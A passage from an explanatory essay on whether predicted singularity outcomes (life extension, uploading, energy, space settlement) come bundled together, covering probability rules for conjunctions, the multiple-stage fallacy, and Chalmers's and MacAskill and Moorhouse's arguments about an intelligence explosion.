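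| Merger or uploading | A route to the singularity | The singularity itself (2024) | — | A slow merger | Uploading, but later |
| New physics | — | — | "All of physics" | Perhaps high-energy physics | Doubtful without more data |
| Abundant energy | — | — | Yes | Yes, in the 2030s | Named in passing |
| Great wealth | A glut even without a singularity | End of poverty | Yes | Yes | A hope for poor countries |
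| Space settlement | In passing | Eventually, the universe | A colony | Perhaps | Avoided as "sci-fi" |
| Upheaval in jobs | Yes | A chapter (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human extinction | One possibility | A chapter called "Peril" (2024) | — | — | Risks in a separate essay |

Every author in the table discusses both great wealth and upheaval in jobs, but Vinge connects the wealth with a future without a singularity, and none of them uses the upheaval to promote the singularity. Vinge's paper and Altman's first essay share little beyond these two topics and superhuman intelligence itself. Someone could accept everything Altman promised in 2024 and still reject Vinge's predictions of immortality and merged minds, and his warning about extinction.

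Human extinction would rule out some of the other predicted outcomes, such as people living to 150, so a bundle that includes it is partly a list of alternatives. New physics, abundant energy and space settlement could still happen without us if machines pursued them. Amodei covers the alternatives in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which everything goes right, while *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from the same definition of powerful AI and discusses the dangers. Altman mentions risks in both of his essays but states most of the benefits as plain forecasts.

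### The argument that ties the bundle together

Most of the optimistic lists rest on one argument. People can't yet do many things, such as prevent Alzheimer's disease or build a cheap fusion reactor, because nobody has worked out how. Working things out takes intelligence, which has always been scarce. Superintelligence would end the scarcity, and the missing technologies would arrive in quick succession. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make is an early version of this argument.

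Biology offers some support. Amodei, who used to work in the field, estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that if there were many more talented researchers, they could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. But his examples are all successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often a good idea had to wait for an experiment.

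The argument tacitly assumes that nothing else becomes the limit once intelligence is plentiful. Amodei illustrates how this can fail with an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Suppose a research project takes ten years, six for thinking and four for waiting on experiments. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. If they think a hundred times as fast, it takes a little over four years, and more intelligence can't bring it below four unless it also reduces the time spent waiting on experiments.

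Altman's predictions depend on energy and good governance as well as intelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress" and writes that with both of them, "(and good governance)", we can theoretically have anything else. Intelligence itself also depends on energy in his essays, since he says that abundant computing requires lots of energy and that the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. Governance matters because it can limit a technology that works. Amodei thinks this happened to nuclear power, whose impact was greatly reduced by regulation and misplaced fears.

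Amodei lists five things that could hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, because cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, which matters for Altman's promises about physics. Third, some systems are too chaotic for even the most intelligent forecaster to predict far ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and their right to refuse. Fifth, physical laws set limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

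The limits on speed affect a single line of research more than the total amount of research. With enough laboratories, a thousand four-year projects could run side by side and produce a thousand results in four years. This explains why Amodei, in his essay, is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, even though the average pace in the first case is at least as fast. One year is too short for a long chain of experiments in which each step depends on the last.

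Amodei himself says these bottlenecks need not be permanent. A superintelligence might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator or improve the system of clinical trials. A reader on the forum LessWrong goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair objection to a firm claim that progress will be slow, but it doesn't show that the bundled predictions would come true together. For that, all the important bottlenecks would have to give way at roughly the same time. Faster drug testing wouldn't speed up particle physics or make a town more willing to accept a reactor.

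In some areas, even abundant intelligence may not help. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance peace or democracy, because conflict has two sides and AI can help both.

### The end of ageing

Amodei bases his forecast of a 150-year lifespan on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century's worth of progress, compressed into a few years, might double it again. He admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different task from slowing ageing. In a population where 40 of every 100 children die at age one and everyone else dies at 66, life expectancy is 40. If doctors save all the children, it rises to 66, although no adult lives longer. Preventing early deaths can't raise life expectancy from 75 to 150, because adults would have to live far longer than they do now.

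He also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and turtles that live for 200 years. This evidence makes slower ageing in humans plausible, but it doesn't establish that a doubling is achievable.

If an AI system designed a drug tomorrow that halved the speed of ageing, it would take a long time to find out whether it worked. In adults, the yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. After one year on the drug, people who started it at 70 would have aged six months less than people who didn't take it, and their risk of dying would be only about 4% lower. After sixteen years, they would have aged eight years less, and their risk would be half as high.

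A larger trial can make up for some of this. If 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, researchers would need about 800,000 people in each group to distinguish the difference in deaths from chance after one year. After ten years, about 600 in each group would be enough. But even the larger trial would only measure the effect of taking the drug for one year. It could not rule out that the benefit fades or that the drug causes cancer in the twelfth year, and thinking faster would not shorten the wait to find out.

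A reliable biomarker would help more. This is something doctors can measure now, such as a substance in blood, that tracks how far a person has aged. Amodei thinks it may be what the field needs most. But a drug might improve the measurement without slowing ageing, so someone has to check at least once that treated people with better readings live longer, which again takes years. Old medical records can show which readings predict death in untreated people, but not what happens when a new drug changes those readings.

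Amodei concedes in a footnote that even if we double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he predicts, we may not know it by then. A 60-year-old who began a successful treatment in 2030 would not turn 150 until 2120. So "AI finds a way to double the lifespan" could come true decades before "people live to 150". Some optimists think we don't need to wait for proof, because medicine only has to reach "escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds more than a year to people's remaining life. Kurzweil expects diligent people to reach it around 2029. Amodei thinks we might reach it once lifespans get to 150, but with no guarantee that biology allows it.

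Amodei's argument also implies that the end of ageing doesn't depend on powerful AI. He asks what human biologists would achieve without AI in the next 50 to 100 years, then assumes that AI achieves the same in five to ten. If this method is sound, people would reach the same results without AI, only later.

### Mind uploading

Uploading a mind means recording the structure and activity of a person's brain in enough detail to run the mind as software. Amodei thinks this is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take more than ten years, even with powerful AI. People usually predict that AGI or superintelligence will come first and then help develop uploading.

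The economist Robin Hanson has argued since his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* that mind uploading could come before human-level AI. Uploading needs a detailed scan of a brain, good models of how each type of brain cell responds to signals, and a computer large enough to run the result, but it doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Engineers can run an old program on a new computer by imitating the old machine, even if nobody remembers how the program works. Similarly, neuroscientists might copy a mind before anyone understands how it thinks.

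The first uploads could then set off the acceleration themselves. A firm that had uploaded one excellent engineer could make a thousand copies of her and, with enough computing power, run each at ten times normal speed. In one year, they would do 10,000 years of engineering work, some of it on better computers for running more copies. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy of such copies that doubles every month or so. The copies might eventually build AGI, in which case uploading would lead to AGI instead of resulting from it.

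So far, events have gone against Hanson's order. AI companies found that they could build very capable systems by training them on large amounts of data, and they didn't need a theory of intelligence either. Brain science has much further to go. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a working copy would take more than a wiring diagram. AGI now looks much likelier to come first because AI research has moved faster, but nothing in the idea of uploading requires that order.

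Kurzweil's best-known plan of this kind is to recreate his father, who died in 1970. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the chapter about Kurzweil, describes how he hopes to do this from 50 boxes of belongings, some DNA and the memories of people who knew his father. This is not really uploading, because no scan of his father's brain exists. The result could at best behave like him, and Kurzweil grants that one can argue it would not be his father.

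### Merging with machines

Vinge saw close connections between people and computers as one way of bringing the singularity about. Altman describes them as one of the wonders that might follow a breakthrough in materials, and he expects only some people to "plug in". Kurzweil goes furthest, defining the singularity in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) as the event in which we merge with AI by adding layers of virtual neurons, housed in remote computers, to our own brains. He expects this around 2045. According to the book's cover, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, years before the singularity. If machines far surpassed us but nobody wanted the implants, there would be no singularity in this sense.

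Vinge explains why connecting brains to computers is hard. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and it might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons, because people can learn to use it. Tapping into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second but would require a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be far harder. He suggested that the hardware might have to be present while the brain forms in the embryo. If so, adults could not get the upgrade, and the first fully merged generation would need about twenty years to grow up.

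The slow kind of link needed no superintelligence. Paralysed people were moving computer cursors with electrodes in their brains in the 2000s.

Vinge also connects merging with the end of ageing. He thought a mind that never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, it would have to keep expanding until it had little in common with the person it started as. If he is right, a very long life is only worth having with some kind of enhancement. But his argument is about lives of thousands of years, so it isn't a reason to reject living to 150 without enhancement.

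### Settling space

In Altman's example, space colonisation comes a year after high-energy physics is solved, but a colony doesn't depend on new physics. Astronauts reached the Moon in 1969 using physics already well understood and computers far weaker than a modern phone. Since then, high costs, the difficulty of life support and a lack of political will have held settlement back. AI could help with the first two, and cheap energy would make rocket fuel cheaper.

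The orbits of Earth and Mars would also delay a Mars colony. With ordinary rockets, good opportunities to launch from Earth come about every 26 months, so engineers who wanted to learn from each mission before sending the next would get at most five attempts in a decade. They could send many habitat designs at each opportunity, just as biologists can run many trials at once, but the people living in the habitats would still need years to find out which ones last.

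## What would make the predictions separable?

"Separable" can refer to logic, causes, odds or timing, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether two predictions are separable. For example, people could settle Mars without superintelligence, but superintelligent engineers would make a Mars colony much more likely. Someone who accepts both points could call the predictions of superintelligence and a Mars colony either separable or linked, depending on which sense they have in mind.

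### Four meanings of "separable"

Two components are logically separable if one could occur without the other and involve no contradiction. Most of the bundle is separable in this sense. One exception is that an intelligence explosion entails recursive self-improvement, although recursive self-improvement doesn't entail an explosion. But superintelligence isn't defined in terms of energy. A world in which machines outthink everyone and electricity costs what it does today may be unlikely, but it isn't contradictory. Anyone who predicts abundant energy on the basis of superintelligence therefore needs a further argument, though that argument could be very good.

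Two components are causally separable if neither helps to bring about the other. Writers who think intelligence is the common limit on progress deny that the components are separable in this sense. AGI might be enough to produce cheap fusion power, or necessary for it, or it might only shorten the work by a few years. Abundant energy could also bring AGI sooner, because AI needs electricity.

Components are separable in the probabilistic sense if learning that one has arrived doesn't change the odds of the other. Statisticians call such components independent. A causal link usually changes the odds, but they can change without one. Suppose that AGI and cheap fusion never influence each other, but both need decades of peace and generous research budgets. A working fusion plant would then be a reason to expect AGI, because it would suggest that the peace and the budgets had lasted. A causal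 link can also leave the odds unchanged. AGI might help engineers design reactors but also provoke a war that stops anyone from building them. If the two effects happened to cancel out, learning that AGI had arrived wouldn't change the odds of cheap fusion.

Finally, two components can arrive decades apart even if both are certain to arrive. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2035 and inevitably leads to cheap fusion, but that designing, licensing and building the plants takes forty years. A prediction that both would arrive by 2050 would be wrong, although the same prediction for 2080 would be right. People who talk about "the singularity" usually mean that its parts will arrive close together, so they need to give either a date by which all the parts will have arrived or a maximum gap between them.

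Two things can be logically separate but strongly correlated, as age and heart attacks are. Imagine 100 men, of whom 40 are over 55 and 10 have had a heart attack, including 9 of the older men. Neither entails the other, since 31 of the older men never had a heart attack and one younger man did. But the rate is 9 in 40 among the older men and only 1 in 60 among the younger ones. If age and heart attacks were independent, we would expect only 4 of the older men to have had one. So we can't multiply the probabilities of two predictions just because they are about different things.

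### Rules for combining probabilities

A conjunction is a claim that several things all happen. It can't be more likely than its least likely part, because every future in which they all happen includes that part. If new physics has a 14% chance, then a conjunction that includes new physics has at most a 14% chance, however likely the other parts are.

To find the exact figure, we need the chain rule. Writing P for probability, the rule for three components is

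P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each factor after the first is the probability of a component given that the components before it in the formula occur. The components can be put in any order, even one that doesn't match the sequence of events. The simpler formula P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is reliable only when the components are independent.

Often nobody knows how the components depend on each other, but we can still put limits on the probability that all of them come true. It can't be higher than the probability of the least likely component. The lower limit depends on the chances of failure. If three components each have a 90% chance of coming true, each has a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 30%. The chance that all three come true is therefore between 70% and 90%. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes the components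 are independent, gives 72.9%. In general, the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the components' probabilities of failing, or zero if that is negative. It is usually zero when the components are unlikely.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AGI has a 0.6 chance of arriving by some date. New physics has a 0.2 chance by then if AGI arrives and 0.05 if it doesn't. Abundant energy has a 0.3 chance with AGI and 0.1 without it. Suppose also that once we know whether AGI has arrived, new physics and abundant energy are independent. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 possible futures.

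| | New physics and abundant energy | New physics only | Abundant energy only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AGI | 36 | 84 | 144 | 336 | 600 |
| Without AGI | 2 | 18 | 38 | 342 | 400 |
| Total | 38 | 102 | 182 | 678 | 1,000 |

New physics arrives in 140 of the 1,000 futures and abundant energy in 220, so their overall probabilities are 0.14 and 0.22. All three components arrive in 36 futures, a probability of 0.036. If we treated the components as independent and multiplied 0.6 by 0.14 by 0.22, we would get about 0.018, half the correct probability.

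In this example, AGI makes new physics four times as likely and abundant energy three times as likely, but the whole bundle occurs in only 6% of the futures with AGI. A component can become much more likely with AGI and still probably not happen. In 58 futures, new physics or abundant energy occurs without AGI.

The table also shows why we can't infer causes from changes in the odds. If AGI arrives, the chance of abundant energy rises from 22% to 30%. If we learn instead that abundant energy has arrived, the chance of AGI rises from 60% to 82%, although the energy may have done nothing to bring AGI about. In this example, new physics and abundant energy don't influence each other, but learning of new physics still raises the chance of abundant energy from 22% to 27%, because new physics is evidence that AGI has arrived.

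If we knew only the three overall probabilities, the bundle's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.14. It would be 0.14 if new physics never came without the other two, and 0 if some obstacle always kept at least one of the three from arriving. Knowing how AGI affects each of the others narrows the range only slightly, to between 0 and 0.12. We got 0.036 by assuming that new physics and abundant energy are independent once we know whether AGI arrives. Someone could reasonably reject this assumption, because new physics might reveal a new source of energy. If new physics raised the chance of abundant energy to 0.6 in futures with AGI, while the average across those futures stayed at 0.3, the bundle's probability would double to 0.072.

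### Why detailed predictions seem likelier

Adding predictions to a story can't raise the chance that all of it comes true, but it often makes the story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people notice that a conjunction can't be likelier than one of its parts. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

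The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. So Tversky and Kahneman told another group that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When students chose a statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error on a version that used rating scales.

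Some psychologists object that people may take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible", in which case their answers are not really mistakes. One of the experiments avoids the word. Students picked a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which could only come up if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence, whose higher share of green makes it look more typical of the die.

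The experiments on forecasting are closest to the case of the singularity. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so the first group can't have read its question as "a suspension but no invasion".

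The same thing happened with a natural disaster. Half of a group of 245 students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. The other half put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1% on average. The second version leaves out every flood that isn't caused by a Californian earthquake.

Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause produces this error because people naturally ask how likely the effect is if the cause occurs, and the answer raises their estimate for the two together. They tested whether the connection mattered by asking about a Mr F., whom researchers had picked at random for a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Another group judged how likely it was that Mr F. had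 had a heart attack and that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, and only 29% of them made the error.

Predictions about the singularity often have the same form as the story about Poland. If someone describes how a superintelligence would design fusion reactors, the reader can easily imagine the reactors once they assume the superintelligence exists. In the invented example, the chance of abundant energy given AGI is 30%, but the chance of both is 18%. A reader who remembers the 30% as the chance of both will overestimate it by two-thirds, even if the argument about reactors is sound.

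People make fewer mistakes when they count cases. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The share fell to 25% when students instead estimated how many of 100 men belonged in each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55 before estimating the combination. A table of possible futures uses both changes.

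Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so their figures don't measure how often readers of futurist books are misled. *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests counting the details that a favourite futurist adds to a prediction. This is useful, but the number of details matters less than how likely each one is given those before it. Adding a detail that has a 95% chance given everything before it lowers the prediction's probability by only one-twentieth.

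### The error of multiplying too many steps

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by dividing a prediction into many steps, giving each one a moderate probability and multiplying until almost nothing is left. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest held by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks for $25 an hour or less, their figure for human cost. It must also be in use on a large scale by 2043. They estimate the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

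| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots become widespread | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
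| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to produce a low number. They argue that theirs is fair because they used conditional probabilities and chose steps general enough to cover many designs of AGI. For example, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI will build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also assume that it will face a higher risk of war, since a country such as Russia might attack if it saw its own economy and army about to be made obsolete by the United States.

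So the paper did not treat the steps as independent when multiplying their probabilities. Critics argued that it still hadn't adjusted the later steps enough. Much of the 30% risk from war comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the earlier steps already assume a massive increase in chip production, and many of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan. A reply defending the paper conceded that the estimate may have relied too much on where factories are now.

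In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) discusses why such adjustments are hard to make. He is answering Yudkowsky, who called this kind of argument the multiple-stage fallacy and used Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 primaries as an example. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages with the same view of Trump that he held before the first one. If Trump had won every contest up to March, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in April should have gone up. jefftk grants that nobody can fully imagine having been surprised several times in a row, which he takes as a reason to give such forecasts less weight.

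Critics also objected that success in one step can make up for failure in another. Suppose that running an AGI has to become 1,000 times cheaper, and that better chips and better algorithms are each equally likely to cut the cost by a factor of 10 or 100. Together they reach 1,000 in three of the four equally likely cases, so the chance of success is 75%. A forecaster who required a factor of 100 from both would put it at 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this error within their third step, where they combine a range of estimates for software with a range for hardware. But they still treat robots and chip production as separate requirements, and better algorithms might allow AGI to work with worse robots or fewer chips.

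It is unclear how far this works for robots. One reply to the critics was that many people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company employs them. If robots can't do most physical jobs even with people controlling them, a human-level AI couldn't do those jobs with the same robots either. A much more capable AI might do more with them.

The last five steps cover only events that slow progress down, which amounts to giving events that speed it up no chance of happening. One critic added three of these: an international race to build AGI, a very expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for 2043, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%, and with a 1% chance each, it rises to about 3%. The critic accepted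 that it may be harder to speed up a world that is decades behind schedule than to delay one that is barely on time, which is a reason to prefer the lower figures.

The most important disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. If early systems can do much of the research on algorithms, chips and robots, success in the first step should greatly raise the chances of the next four. If they are only helpful tools, the original numbers are more reasonable.

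Multiplying the probabilities of each step can still be a good method. jefftk defends it with the example of online businesses, which estimate how many visitors will get through each step towards a purchase. This works better than guessing the final figure directly. But an online shop can measure each step on thousands of visitors, while each step towards AGI will happen at most once. Without data, people tend to choose moderate numbers because extreme ones feel overconfident. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step will give a ten-step prediction at most an 11% chance, and a twenty-step prediction at most about 1%. Splitting a step in two can then change the answer without any new information.

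### What the 2023 estimate means now

The 0.4% estimate is low largely because of how it defines transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that an AGI as intelligent as a human, able to advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, would not count if it needed too much computing power. Nor would robots that can do most human labour but cost more than low-paid workers. They consider transformative AGI rather likely by 2100. Their estimate is therefore the chance of getting intelligence, low cost, robots and mass production all before 2043, which is compatible with a high chance that AGI itself arrives by then.

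The estimate depends on which steps it includes. The contest's organisers were mainly interested in threats to human survival, and one critic pointed out that a superintelligence could be dangerous without low running costs or good robots. Without those two steps, the same figures give about 4%. Without the need for more chips and power as well, they give 9%.

Events have given us reasons to change some of the estimate's inputs, though they can't have refuted it, because in late 2026 the deadline is still more than sixteen years away. AI systems have become much better at programming and mathematics since 2023. Someone who treated the first two steps as certain on that evidence and changed nothing else would get 1.7%. If they were also certain that running costs will fall below $25 an hour, they would get 10%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought would be hard to exceed with reasonable inputs.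 If the other two technical steps, robots and chip production, were certain as well, the estimate would be 38%. It could then rise further only if the risks of derailment fell.

The first three steps are not settled, because they cover nearly all human work, including physical work, and progress in software is weaker evidence about physical work. The paper lists 31 predictions about when self-driving cars would arrive, the earliest from 1940, and grades 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as unknown. In 2026, LeCun could still object that cars didn't drive themselves everywhere. Even so, 0.4% now looks too low, because the two lowest numbers in the calculation are for how fast AI learns and how much it costs to run, and AI has advanced quickly on both for work done on a computer.

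### Adding up too many routes

Enthusiasts can overstate an event's probability by listing many ways it could happen, just as sceptics can understate it by listing many steps it requires. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each way and adding them up can make the event seem almost certain. The post notes that people rarely do the sum explicitly. More often they just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough.

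Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence show how much this can matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computers, networks, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement each have a 30% chance of producing it by some date. These chances can't be added, which would give an impossible 120%, because the sum would double-count futures in which two routes succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, so that they succeed or fail together, it is 30%. Vinge's routes probably share some obstacles. Whatever stopped computers from becoming superhuman, for example, might stop networks too.

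## Does human-level AI lead to an intelligence explosion?

Critics of the 0.4% estimate disagreed with it most about how much AI would speed up its own development. This also matters for the first link in most bundles of predictions, the claim that human-level AI would lead to AI far more capable than people. I. J. Good thought this link was beyond question. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) breaks the argument for it into steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

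### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, with the gap between humans and mice as his yardstick. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

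"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise comes with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate, but Chalmers replies that engineers could build machines that use those processes too. He answers Searle by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether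 or not it understood anything.

The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, and that we would find ourselves on one of them however unlikely it was to evolve. Chalmers gives the argument from evolution only a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain either. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the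 learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI companies now rely on machine learning, so this premise looks easier to accept than the other two. It also doesn't require AI to improve itself, because human engineers could extend the method.

The third premise is Good's feedback loop, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

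Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. He says that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. I think these objections show that the example isn't enough to establish proportionality.

 

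Chalmers concedes in his reply that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. He also reports a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Because teaching includes training teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people expect one. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of human brains would limit the process anyway. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One difference is that engineers can give an AI more computing power, while teachers can't expand the capacity of a pupil's brain.

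### What would explode?

In 1996, Yudkowsky described a speed explosion, in which computers speed up their own design. Chalmers calls an intelligence explosion logically independent of this. A speed explosion doesn't require any designer to have a better idea than a human could, and an intelligence explosion could in principle happen slowly.

He also considers what would happen if they occurred together. Suppose each generation takes two years of the designers' own time, and each new system is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. By our clocks, all the generations again fit into four years. After ten generations, a day or two before the four years are up, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so speed would account for most of the change outsiders noticed.

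Chalmers thinks that making machines faster and more numerous might bring them close to superintelligence even if their algorithms could hardly be improved. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

Chalmers's argument requires some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. Other abilities that people care about must also increase along with it. The argument doesn't assume that there is a single thing called intelligence. Chalmers summarises it as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that systems actually use the abilities they have.

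Whether the predicted outcomes occur together depends partly on whether other abilities improve along with the ability to design AI. AI could become far better at programming AI without becoming much better at settling wars or running experiments. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would increase with design ability than that happiness would increase with it.

He also points out that a system worse than people at most things could set off the process if it were good enough at improving AI. An intelligence explosion might therefore come before AGI and produce it.

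### The condition for acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) replace the proportionality thesis with a condition that people can try to measure. Progress will be rapid and sustained only if each doubling of research input at least doubles output, over many doublings. In the example below, input is the total amount of research so far, and output is how much research AI can do per year. The return is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input.

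Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and they take a year to double the total amount of research done so far. The next doubling requires twice as much research. If the AI is twice as capable after the first doubling (a return of 1), the second doubling also takes a year, and progress is exponential. With a return above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and with a return below 1 it takes more. The table compares returns of 1.2 and 0.8. For simplicity, the AI improves only at the end of each doubling.

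| Doubling of total research | Time taken, return 1.2 | Capability afterwards | Time taken, return 0.8 | Capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 2.3 | 12 months | 1.7 |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 5.3 | 13.8 months | 3.0 |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 12 | 15.8 months | 5.3 |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 64 | 20.9 months | 16 |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 4,096 | 41.8 months | 256 |

With a return of 1.2, the ten doublings take less than six years, and all later doublings together would take less than two more years if nothing else ran out. With a return of 0.8, the ten doublings take about twenty years, and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before.

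The AI in the slower case still becomes 256 times as capable in twenty years. A return below 1 rules out an explosion but doesn't keep AI at human level. For progress to level off, the return has to keep falling, as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that estimates from several areas of software generally put the return above 1, but they give only a roughly even chance that AI research by AI systems would make software progress accelerate. For progress to keep accelerating, the return has to stay above 1 as the easy improvements run out, and past data may overstate the return. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. Some of the improvement that the estimates attribute to researchers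 may therefore have come from larger experiments.

### Why free researchers may not be enough

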